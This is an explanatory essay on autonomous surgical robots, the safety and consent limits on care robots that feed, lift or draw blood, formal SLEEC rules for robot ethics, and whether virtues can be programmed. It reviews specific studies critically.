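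Two neural networks control the robot. Every three seconds, the high-level planner processes recent images from the endoscope and outputs an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. It also checks whether something has gone wrong and, if so, outputs a correction instead, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The low-level network turns either kind of instruction into about two seconds of movement.

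Both networks learned from demonstrations. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as more than 18,000 short recordings, about 20 hours in total, from 34 pig gallbladders. In some recordings, the demonstrators deliberately began with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover. These examples matter because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If a robot got each of 17 tasks right 98% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would complete all 17 in about 71% of operations. A robot that can detect a missed grasp and try again does much better.

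SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders it had not seen in training. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would, but nobody corrected its movements. At one point the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner picked the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot could still finish because the planner could choose again three seconds later, but in a living patient some mistakes would cause harm before then.

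The procedure's 17 steps involved only four kinds of action: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position. Eight successes are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. Even a perfect record over hundreds of such organs would not resolve the main difficulty, which is that the experiment left out so much of surgery.

The organs lay outside the body, so nothing bled or moved with breathing, and no patient could deteriorate. The researchers added red dye, and the robot coped with the change in appearance. But unlike blood during live surgery, the dye did not well up and hide the artery, and nobody had to stop it within a minute.

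People had also done much of the difficult work in advance. Before clipping anything, a surgeon separates the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue until she can clearly identify each one. Hansen and colleagues explain that the team did this dissection on the training organs before recording. A third robotic arm then held the tissue still, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was unusual, for instance where the artery crossed the duct or branched.

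That exclusion affects what the robot can have learned. The tasks refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are typically the duct and the artery. In organs with two neatly separated tubes, a robot can succeed by working on the left one and then the right one, without having learned what either carries. A surgeon has to know what each tube carries, because in some patients the artery is not where she expects it, and cutting the wrong tube can injure someone for life. Because the instructions are in words, a supervisor can read what the robot is about to do and object, but she can't learn from them why it picked that tube.

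The university claimed more than the experiment showed. In its announcement, it described the work as an operation on a "lifelike patient" and quoted Krieger as saying that robots could now "truly understand surgical procedures". It also said that the robot had learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons, but Hansen and colleagues report that the demonstrators were two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident. The abstract of *SRT-H* claims only "step-level autonomy".

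### From the bench to live animals

Other groups have reported autonomous work inside living animals. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong, a robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. These are useful tasks for a surgical assistant, but none of them involves cutting tissue.

The Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot says its Toumai robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a 30 kg pig by itself on 24 December 2025, according to News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. The company says the robot got 88% of the procedure right at the first attempt and corrected the rest. A company statement is weak evidence for this, and the 88% is hard to interpret without knowing what went wrong in the other 12%. A clip that misses the duct adds a few seconds, whereas a torn duct may require a much bigger operation.

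*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) gives far more detail. The team trained a policy to remove a live rabbit's appendix with an electric cutter. They believe it is the first learned policy to activate such a cutter in a living animal. The paper is a conference submission, and several of its authors, including Yee, list the company Rosota among their affiliations.

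Most keyhole surgery is still done with hand-held instruments, and the only record left is the video. Yee and colleagues attached small sensors to the instruments' shafts, outside the body, to record each tool's depth and angle and whether its jaws were open. A surgeon then operated on four live rabbits while the sensors recorded 849 usable demonstrations, totalling just over two hours.

At most four of those 849 recorded demonstrations can show the electric cutter dividing living tissue. In each animal, the surgeon rehearsed repeatedly with the current off, then divided the appendix once with it on.

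The team tested the policy on four other rabbits in a single day, using two general-purpose robot arms. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position against the demonstrations and handed over control, which she could take back at any moment. In three rabbits, the policy then grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the cutting instrument and cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. It was in control for 34 seconds in the first animal, 17 in the second and 15 in the third. All four rabbits survived the one-week observation period.

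During the cut, the surgeon also had to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. No safety system could have done this for her. The policy takes in only a fifth of a second at a time, which is too little to tell how far the operation has progressed. The team had built a predictor to identify the phase from the endoscope video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of steps, about the same as random guessing among four phases (25%).

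Yee and colleagues attribute this failure to a difference between the endoscope images at deployment and those used in training. The predictor could only move forwards through the phases, so it couldn't go back after jumping ahead. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, it typically reached the final phase, cutting, within about eleven seconds and stayed there. Losing track of an operation in this way would be dangerous however precisely the robot moved.

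Yee and colleagues write, "We do not claim full autonomy", which is fair. Their robot is closest to level 2 on Yang and colleagues' surgical scale, where the robot carries out a task that the surgeon starts and monitors. But even a level 2 robot that sews a row of stitches would normally keep track of its own place in the row.

### Permission to cut

An electric cutter can burn through bowel as easily as through an appendix. Before it could fire, the policy's request had to pass five gates:

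1. The signal had to exceed an activation threshold.
2. The policy had to make the request twice in a row.
3. The jaw of the cutting instrument had to be closed.
4. The system had to be armed.
5. An operator's interlock had to permit firing.

The first two gates filter out weak or momentary signals. The third prevents the cutter from firing with its jaws open, when the tip could burn whatever it touches. The interlock lets a person block the cut regardless of the policy's output.

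None of the gates checks what is between the jaws. If the policy had closed them on a loop of bowel and requested current twice, the three automatic conditions on the signal and the jaw would have been met. Only someone watching the screen could have known that the cut was wrong. A gate that recognised the tissue would be much more valuable, but much harder to build, because it would have to identify tissue correctly in the same images that the phase predictor got wrong.

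Yee and colleagues report that the jaw was closed in all 108 recorded samples of cutting, which cover 10.8 seconds. This confirms that the third gate worked, but it provides little evidence about the policy, which could not have fired with the jaw open anyway.

The team also set error limits that the policy had to meet on held-out recordings before they used it on a live animal. The limits were 5% for firing when it should not and 30% for failing to fire when it should, and the policy's rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The limits are rightly unequal, because a missed cut usually wastes time, while a false one burns tissue. How unequal they should be is an ethical decision, much like choosing the weight in a car's cost function.

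In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward configuration at the handover, and a safeguard that keeps the joints within their range stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon completed the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues count this as a failure of the controller instead of the policy. That distinction helps engineers find the fault, but the patient depends on the whole system, so the success rate should be counted as three out of four.

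The stop was also about as safe as a stop in surgery can be, because nothing had been cut and a surgeon who could do the whole operation was standing by. If the same safeguard had halted the arm during the cut, she would have had to take over with the tissue partly divided and an instrument possibly in her way. The study doesn't show how well such a takeover would go.

Keyhole instruments pivot where they pass through a port in the abdominal wall, and they can injure the wall if they push sideways there. The policy did better than people at keeping the shaft close to this pivot. Under the policy, the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm from it, against a limit of 5 mm. The arms exceeded the limit that day only while a person was controlling them remotely.

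### A better score and a worse surgeon

Yee and colleagues first had to choose among 31 designs for the policy. The usual way is to hold back some of the recordings, have each design predict what the surgeon did next, and choose the one with the smallest error. They calculated that error, but they also had each design operate in a simulator for 16 episodes of 15 seconds each.

An episode counted as a safety violation if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the port, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the floor. An episode counted as a full approach if the policy lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the instrument's jaws on tissue without a violation.

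One group of designs differed only in how much of the vision network the team retrained on the surgical recordings. The team could leave the network, already trained on a large general collection of images, as it was or retrain its last few layers, called blocks.

| Blocks retrained | Error on held-out recordings | Episodes with a safety violation | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
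| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The error on recorded data fell with each extra block, from 0.152 to 0.142 overall, while safety violations rose from 6% to 69%. The design with the lowest error on recorded data was the most dangerous in the table.

The likely explanation is that the two tests measure different skills. On a recording, the surgeon has acted correctly up to that point, and the policy has to predict only the next moment. When the policy is in control, its own small errors move the instrument into positions that don't appear in the recordings, and it must choose what to do from there. A network closely fitted to the recordings can be excellent at predicting the surgeon's next move but poor at controlling the instrument itself.

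Another comparison shows that tests on recorded data can miss a fault. The sensors in the early experiments reported depth about a third of a second later than angle. Without a correction for this delay, the error on recorded data was lower, at 0.138 instead of 0.148, but in the simulator the policy lifted the appendix without a violation in 19% of episodes instead of 81%. The recordings used for scoring presumably contained the same delay, so the fault could not be detected from them.

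Safety violations alone would also have been a poor basis for choosing a design. The network with no retraining had the fewest, but it completed a full approach in only 44% of episodes, and a robot that did nothing would have had no violations. Yee and colleagues chose the design with one retrained block because it completed the most full approaches. It had three violations in 16 episodes, compared with one for the network with no retraining, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, they accepted some risk in simulation to get a robot that completed the task more often.

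The experiment ran only sixteen episodes per design, so its percentages are rough, and the team did not match the stiffness of the simulated organs to real ones. The chosen design had no violations in about 18 minutes on a cadaver, or in the live rabbits, so the simulator's 19% does not predict the rate in real tissue. Nobody tested the four-block design on an animal to see whether it was as dangerous as it looked. But the gap between 6% and 69% is too wide to be luck, and it is a serious warning to any hospital or regulator offered accuracy on recorded operations as evidence of safety.

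Yee and colleagues also conclude that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. They had first trained a policy on cadavers, and starting from that version made no difference to whether the final policy met the limits for use in live animals. If they are right, success on organs outside the body is a poor predictor of how a robot such as SRT-H would perform inside the body. But they made this comparison on recordings, which their own results give reason to distrust.

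### Remote control in the headlines

In July 2026, news outlets reported that humanoid robots had operated on live pigs. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) corrects its headline in a subheading, which states that human surgeons controlled the robots' movements. El Tabloide's *Por primera vez, robots humanoides realizan una cirugía en un cerdo vivo* reported that two robots had performed the second operation autonomously.

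*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the removal of two gallbladders by a humanoid robot. A senior surgeon controlled the robot from a console, and another surgeon or a clinical fellow assisted at the bedside. The robot made no surgical decisions. The surgeons placed the clips by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot, so the humanoid did not do the part of the operation that SRT-H had practised.

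Some of the confusion came from UC San Diego itself. Its *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* says in its title that people controlled the robots, but describes the second operation as the work of a "robot-robot team". Liang and colleagues report that a second humanoid helped only briefly, during the first operation, and that people provided most of the assistance in both.

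The study tested whether a cheap general-purpose humanoid robot could hold ordinary surgical instruments well enough to be useful. The surgeon actively controlled the robot for 56 minutes in the first pig operation and 32 in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate it eight times in the first operation and four in the second, which also involved a small bile spill and some bleeding from the liver. The paper's measurements don't support the claim by Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, in the university's announcement that the humanoid is just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. In a standard exercise of moving small objects between pegs, surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci surgical robot and 560 with the humanoid.

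These operations may improve access to surgery in remote places, as the researchers hope. They are not evidence that a robot can operate alone, but a patient who has read only the headlines might reasonably believe that it can when a surgeon offers her "robotic surgery".

As of early December 2026, no learned policy was known to have operated on a human patient. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* (1 December 2026) still described autonomous surgery as experimental and a long way from a complete operation on a person. The human cases in the news involved remote control. WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026) reports that a surgeon in Florida removed a man's prostate while at another hospital 35 miles away, controlling the instruments himself throughout.

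## What must a robot respect when it feeds, lifts or draws blood?

A surgical patient consents beforehand and then sleeps through the operation, but someone whom a robot feeds or lifts is usually awake and can change her mind partway through. She may also depend on the machine several times a day for years, so small indignities add up. Engineers have expressed the duty not to hurt her in numbers, but her right to be asked, to refuse and to be left alone is much harder to put into software.

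### How hard a robot may press

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people come from factories. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, its central idea is that accidental contact must not cause pain or injury. The specification lists limits on force and pressure for 29 places on the body.

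Some of these limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, which Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) summarise in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, steadily increasing the force until it hurt. On the chewing muscle, which a feeding robot could easily bump, the median pain threshold was 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag of flour. A tenth of the volunteers felt pain there at 9 newtons or less. The median for the pad of the index finger was far higher, at 58 newtons.

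Pressure matters as well as force, because a hard edge concentrates the load. Ten newtons spread over two square centimetres of the back of a spoon averages 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a tenth of a square centimetre of its rim averages 100. The median volunteer in Mainz felt pain at the jaw at a peak pressure of 66.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 protect people less than "no pain" suggests. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* explains that the specification treats the third quartile of volunteers' results as the representative value. If a limit is set at the third quartile of pain thresholds, three-quarters of people already feel some pain when the robot reaches it. The study's own volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) add in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits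 for Physically Safe Interactions* that most of the limits were preliminary estimates from earlier literature. They tested 112 people with a clamp and a swinging pendulum, and found that men's and women's thresholds differ in some parts of the body.

All this evidence comes from people fit enough to volunteer, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results cannot readily be applied to sick people. A patient on blood thinners may bruise at a force that a metalworker barely notices, and someone with nerve damage may not feel a robot's grip injuring them. Even a healthy person's pain threshold varies over time, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*.

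The factory standards aren't meant to cover care. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part about installing robots, excludes medical uses and "healthcare of a person". The part about the robots themselves excludes lifting or transporting people, according to a catalogue entry for ISO (2025).

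Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. The edition published by ISO (2014) covers mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. Its replacement was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft takes account of physical contact between people and robots, but ISO says it is not intended for medical applications. The standard could therefore cover a robot that carries a resident across her bedroom, but one that draws blood would have to satisfy medical-device law.

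Pain is also a poor guide to whether the robot should touch her. A needle hurts and breaks the skin, but that is acceptable if she has agreed to it. A spoon held against her closed lips with one newton of force doesn't hurt, but it is still an attempt to feed her against her will. Behrens and colleagues made a similar judgement when they tested the chest muscle on men but not on women "out of respect for personal boundaries", a decision they could not have based on force measurements.

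### Machines in use and on trial

Feeding robots are already on sale. One of them, Obi, is a tabletop arm that scoops food from bowls and carries it to the user's mouth. For *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), occupational therapists and four residents with limited mobility at a home in Virginia compared Obi's ordinary spoon with a new utensil. Research systems offer more choice. FEAST, for example, uses a language model to adjust the robot's plan for the meal when the user speaks or types a request. Its developers consulted 21 disabled people and then ran it in homes for five days with two community researchers, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026). That paper reports that trials outside the laboratory have gone well for safety and comfort, but that cost, complexity and limited adaptability remain obstacles.

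The trials are small, and some of the testers could have fed themselves. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), Henry Evans, who has severe motor impairments, used a feeding robot at home in two sessions a day. But nine able-bodied students accounted for 540 of the study's feedings, and its able-bodied first author for another 428. Able-bodied testers can lean back or push the spoon away, so they learn little about what it is like to be fed by a robot when you can't do either.

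The Dutch company Vitestro has developed a machine that draws blood by finding a vein with ultrasound and inserting the needle by itself. Companies have also begun to sell humanoid robots for the home. When 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, it said remote staff could guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

Robots that lift people are supported by less evidence than their videos suggest, but recent research has examined what care staff think of the idea. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (August 2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues surveyed 298 people with professional experience in or ties to healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched videos of four machines: a cart that delivers supplies, a robot that helps patients into bed, one that measures vital signs and an exoskeleton that helps people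 walk. They rated each machine on seven-point scales and could add comments.

The ratings were favourable overall. Among the Americans, the bed robot was rated lowest, at 5.5, and the exoskeleton highest, at 6.1. Respondents in Mexico and Chile gave the same two robots 6.1 and 6.6. Across both groups, the exoskeleton scored about a third of a point higher than the bed robot on an ethical scale. An exoskeleton is strapped to the patient's body, so touch itself can hardly explain the bed robot's lower ratings. Londoño and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the exoskeleton as supporting the patient's own movement. With the bed robot, they worried about accidents, and one wrote, "I would only be afraid of it hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning." Another pointed out that a slow robot may not save any time if someone has to watch it.

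Respondents disagreed about how being moved by a machine would affect a patient's dignity. Some thought it could make her feel less of a person, but others expected it to spare her the embarrassment of depending on a colleague to move her. Many wanted a human to oversee the robots. Respondents in Mexico and Chile, who often mentioned cost and unequal access, were less likely to expect to use such robots themselves.

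These differences are small, and they come from people who watched videos of the machines rather than working with them. The respondents were also the people who do the lifting and risk injuring their backs. Patients might answer differently, particularly about dignity.

### Asking, waiting and stopping

A robot can ask permission before every contact without using words. Asking aloud before each of forty spoonfuls could make a meal unbearable. Instead, the robot can hold the spoon a few centimetres from the mouth of the woman in the opening example until she leans forward or opens her mouth, so that she agrees to each mouthful by taking it. When she turns her head to answer her daughter, the robot doesn't have to work out whether she is refusing or chatting, because it should wait in either case.

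Stopping is more complicated when a robot is lifting someone. If she says "stop" in mid-air, the robot should lower her to the nearest safe surface, and it should tell her before the lift that it will do this. A patient who agrees to one attempt at drawing blood has not agreed to a second if the needle misses the vein. If she changes her mind halfway through, the robot must take the needle out safely, even if the laboratory needed another tube.

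Privacy matters even when the robot isn't touching anyone. In a standard research example, repeated in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when its user asks. If she is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why. But if she is also highly distressed, it opens them, because an upset person shouldn't have to argue with a machine. A nurse would probably hand her a dressing gown first, but the rule doesn't include that option.

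Remote staff make privacy harder to protect. If a man lets a robot help him in the bathroom, that does not mean he has agreed to let a stranger watch through its camera. He needs to know when a person is connected, what that person can see, and how to make the robot stop or continue without them. He should also be able to decide separately for the kitchen and the bathroom whether to allow remote viewing.

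Patients are also entitled to the truth about the machine. Respondents in Londoño and colleagues' study feared that psychiatric patients and children might not understand what a robot is, which could frighten them. Someone with dementia might take a talking robot for a nurse. Carers sometimes let a comforting mistake pass because each correction would cause fresh distress, and a robot need not repeatedly announce what it is either. But that doesn't justify designing the robot to encourage the mistake, for example by giving it the voice of a patient's daughter so that the patient eats more. If a patient asks whether the robot is a person, it should say no.

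A care home that buys a feeding robot may also be tempted to send the carer elsewhere at lunchtime, when some residents have their longest conversation of the day. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that care is a relationship and not just a set of tasks, and many of Londoño and colleagues' respondents likewise wanted robots to support carers without replacing them. But the person being helped should choose between a carer and a robot. A man who wants to eat with friends may prefer a robot to a carer's arm across the table, and others would rather have a machine than a stranger help them undress.

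### When she refuses food or medicine

Suppose a woman with diabetes takes insulin before lunch and then refuses the meal. Her blood sugar may fall dangerously low, but a robot must not force her to eat, because she is an adult capable of deciding for herself and could choke if she resists. The English rule that surgery without consent is battery also applies to force-feeding.

If she refuses food, the robot may not feed her, but it can still move the spoon away, tell her once and plainly what the danger is, and call a nurse. Few adults want a machine to report them for skipping lunch, so it would help to agree with her in advance which refusals it will report. For example, it might call a nurse if she refuses a meal after taking insulin, but it shouldn't report an uneaten biscuit.

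The same approach works for most medicines, though missing a dose of an epilepsy drug is far more dangerous than missing a vitamin tablet. The robot should not hide either one in her soup.

A refusal is harder to handle when it comes from someone with advanced dementia who needs a drug and can't understand why it matters. The law may then allow treatment in her best interests, but someone has to judge whether treatment would serve them, and find out whether she is refusing the drug or only a tablet that is hard to swallow. The robot should call a person who can do this. Staff should be close by because waiting will sometimes harm her, but even then the robot should not insist that she take the drug.

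### From a principle to a rule

SLEEC rules express duties like these, and other social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms, in a form that software can check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates these rules on a prototype home robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot brings the ingredients for a pasta dish and calls for help if the user falls.

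One way to write a rule for a robot is to start from a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and look for something concrete that can stand in for it. When a robot finds a person on the floor, the stand-in is whether that person agrees to a call for help. The robot must be able to detect that agreement, which it does through speech recognition. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users then write a rule with a trigger, a response, a time limit and any exceptions. In this case, the rule is that when the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes.

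A feeding robot could have two rules in the same style:

```
F1  when SpoonFilled then OfferSpoon within 10 seconds
F2  when LowGlucoseAlarm then OfferSpoon within 5 minutes
```

These rules are compatible, but F1 ignores refusals. Its designers therefore add an exception so that the robot leaves her in peace for a while:

```
F1  when SpoonFilled then OfferSpoon within 10 seconds
    unless userRefuses then not OfferSpoon within 15 minutes
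```

Suppose the person being fed refuses a full spoon at noon, and the glucose alarm sounds at 12:02. Rule F2 requires the robot to make another offer by 12:07, but rule F1 forbids one until 12:15, so the robot will break a rule whatever it does.

Software can find such a conflict before anyone builds the robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods. One checks pairs of rules over time to see whether the robot could always obey both. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents the other, a tool that analyses the whole set of rules. It also looks for rules that are redundant, fail to prevent a stated harm, or are so strict that the robot can't do its job.

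People still have to choose the repair. Cutting the fifteen minutes to one would remove the conflict, but the robot could then start offering food again a minute after every refusal, even when her glucose was normal. A better repair changes the second rule:

```
F2  when LowGlucoseAlarm then CallNurse within 1 minute
```

Her refusal stands, and somebody who can talk to her is on the way. A rule that kept the offer of food and had the robot call the nurse only if she had already refused would leave a gap. She might refuse after the alarm, when the robot had already made its offer, and nothing would then require it to call anyone. The checker could expose this gap, provided someone had specified that low glucose with no food and no nurse must never happen.

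Calinescu and colleagues' own repair is less satisfactory. In their example, the fall rule conflicts with another that requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If she has fallen and refused a call when the alarm goes off, the robot can't obey both. They remove the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, but after that minute nothing in the rule stops the robot from calling against her wishes. Read strictly, the rule could also delay the call about a fire, although in their description of the running robot a smoke alarm takes priority. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the fall rule would have let the robot call about a fire without weakening her refusal.

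Their second repair is better. The original rule banned the call whenever she did not agree. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot would never have called for the person who needed it most. The revised rule bans the call only if she is responsive, so the robot must ask whether she is all right and detect whether she answers.

A similar problem arises when a patient changes her consent midway. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose new consent settings rule out tracking her outdoors while the system is already doing so. The system must stop tracking to respect her choice, but it must also continue in order to monitor her health. The LEGOS-SLEEC tool detects that the system would get stuck. If the patient is a capable adult, the system should stop tracking her, but the tool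 can't determine that.

A set of rules can be consistent and still be bad. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into formal logic, says that an ethical review of the whole system remains essential. Calinescu and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot may have to be cancelled if nobody can find rules that the people involved accept and the machine can follow.

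### A humanoid in the exercise room

A robot won't necessarily follow rules just because they have been checked on paper. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built software that applies SLEEC rules while the robot works (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). In their scenario, a humanoid robot helps people with diabetes through a rehabilitation programme of exercise and diet.

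The software is separate from the robot's normal control program and has three main parts. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions the rules can use, so that 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". An enforcer applies the rules to those conditions to determine what the robot must do. An executor translates the result into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. Staff can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software.

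The robot must follow nine rules, including the following. If a patient wants privacy, the robot closes the door before she exercises, but if the room is too warm, it asks whether it may leave the door open. It shares her medical data only with authorised people and with her consent. At mealtimes it gently wakes her if she is asleep, unless she is dreaming, in which case it tells a nurse.

The rules on food are more paternalistic. If she asks to eat between meals, the robot explains why she can't, unless her glucose is low. If she wants something outside her diet, it explains why she should keep to the plan and brings the planned meal anyway, unless her exercise results allow a change or she is particularly distressed. De Sanctis and colleagues label these rules as reducing her autonomy and dignity. A nurse may advise a capable adult against a biscuit, but telling her she "cannot eat" is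 too strong. None of the nine rules covers what the robot should do if she wants no meal at all or refuses her medicine.

The exercise rule shows how much can depend on the word "unless". If a patient is not exercising during a session, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute. There are three exceptions, in this order:

1. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to continue.
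3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In this system, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones also hold. The robot therefore first encourages a patient who hurts her knee after three repetitions. If she hurts it on the last repetition, she has done enough, so the first exception does not hold and the robot shows her the next exercise.

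De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order as a way to distinguish low motivation from a physical problem and avoid needless interruptions. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming. But pain that isn't severe is still a reason to stop, and an unnecessary visit from a nurse does much less harm than a worse injury. In Calinescu and colleagues' rule language, the last exception that holds appears to override the others, so the same words would make the robot alert the nurse at once.

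De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and it chose the response they expected every time. This is good evidence that it follows the rules. But they derived the expected responses from the same reading of "unless", so a robot that encouraged an injured patient would have passed.

The software took 76 milliseconds on average to respond and 104 at most, which is quick enough for conversation. A spoon moving at 20 cm per second would travel about two centimetres during the longest delay, so the arm's own controller should handle pulling back when someone coughs. Part of the delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses in the rules, but this matters only for rule sets much larger than researchers have written so far.

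The team ran the 750 tests on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with simulated sensor readings and actions. They demonstrated only the exercise rule on ARI, the humanoid. The version on ARI does not yet implement time limits, so it does not enforce the minute's rest that the rule requires before the next exercise. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all computing researchers who had published on SLEEC methods. De Sanctis and colleagues report no trial with patients.

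## Can the virtues of a good surgeon, nurse or driver be programmed?

When a patient hurts her knee on the last repetition of an exercise, a nurse stops the session because she can see that the pain matters more than the programme. The nurse doesn't first work through an ordered list of exceptions, as the humanoid in the exercise room does. Philosophers since Aristotle have treated this ability to see what matters as part of good character. A machine that had it would need far fewer rules with exceptions.

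### What a virtue is

Aristotle held that the virtues of a thing are the qualities that let it serve its purpose well. The virtues of a human being are traits such as courage and honesty, which people need to live well and acquire by practice. Each lies between two faults, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. No formula gives the midpoint, and finding it takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires.

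Correct behaviour alone doesn't establish a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), last revised in May 2026, describes a virtue as a settled disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways. Someone who tells the truth only because she fears being caught lying isn't honest, even though she says the same things as an honest person. The entry therefore calls it reckless to credit people with a virtue after one good action or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing their reasons.

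That warning applies to machines as well. A car that slows down outside a school on a thousand mornings may be responding to the children its cameras detect or only to a low speed limit stored in its map. Its behavior would reveal the difference only when the children were somewhere else, such as at a fair in the park on a Saturday.

*The virtues in medical practice* (Pellegrino and Thomasma, 1993) discusses eight virtues: fidelity to trust, compassion, practical wisdom, justice, fortitude, temperance, integrity and self-effacement (putting the patient's interests before one's own). These virtues follow from the purpose of medicine. *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context* (Olivieri, 2018) explains that a sick person has to reveal her weaknesses to someone with far more knowledge and power, so she needs a doctor who will not exploit them.

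Olivieri also explains that Pellegrino divides the patient's good into four parts. The most important is whatever the patient believes gives life its meaning. The others are the patient's capacity to reason and choose, their view of what would be good for them in their present situation, and the medical benefit. Today's surgical robots contribute directly only to the medical benefit. The other three parts influence what the robot does only through a surgeon, for example when the surgeon draws the outline for a prostate operation to suit what the patient has said.

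According to *Towards an Empirically Informed Account of Phronesis in Medicine* (2016), Pellegrino and Thomasma call practical wisdom "indispensable" because it coordinates the other virtues. A compassionate doctor without it may become too involved to think clearly, or may hide a painful truth from a patient who needs to know it.

Drivers take no professional oath, but people still expect them to be patient, attentive and considerate. A good driver also needs practical wisdom, since waving a pedestrian across the road is considerate only if the car in the next lane has stopped too.

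### Can a code capture what a good nurse sees?

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require, and compares this sensitivity to perception. He argues that however carefully she wrote down what she knows as a set of rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

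The feeding robot, for example, is programmed to offer no food for fifteen minutes after the woman refuses a spoonful. If she refused because the soup was too hot, she may want it in two minutes, so the programmers add an exception for hot food. Then she refuses because her daughter has just phoned with bad news, and fifteen minutes is too short. Each exception may be right, but a nurse in the room would not have needed any of them.

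McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always decides by weighing reasons. When courage requires someone to stay in danger, he holds that the danger is no reason at all to leave, because other reasons have "silenced" it rather than outweighed it. Similarly, a good surgeon who needs another minute to identify an artery doesn't balance that minute against the length of her waiting list.

A surgeon can tell when to ignore a delay and when the delay has become dangerous, such as when the patient is bleeding. A cost function can't ignore delay because every second adds to the score, while a hard constraint ignores it even when the patient is bleeding.

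Programmers may also find it difficult to build one virtue at a time. McDowell argues that real kindness requires fairness, because sparing one person's feelings is sometimes wrong when someone else's rights are at stake. A care robot that always comforted the most distressed resident might leave a quieter one waiting for her medicine. For McDowell, the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity, so nobody can fully have one without the others.

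One reply is that the dispute is only about how detailed the rules are. *Virtues and rules* argues that even philosophers who distrust moral principles must accept rules in one sense, because two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If stopping was right in one case and wrong in another, some fact about the two cases explains why, and a detailed enough rule could include it. This is persuasive as an argument about what rules are, but it is less helpful to an engineer, whose rules must be short enough to write and refer to things that sensors can detect.

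Formosa and Ryan offer a more practical reply in *Making Moral Machines* (2020). Nobody can write down explicit rules for playing Go like an expert, but machines became expert players anyway, and they may be able to learn morality from examples in a similar way. This reply fits McDowell's account rather well. If virtue resembles perception, a network that learns to recognise things without written rules seems a better candidate for virtue than a rulebook.

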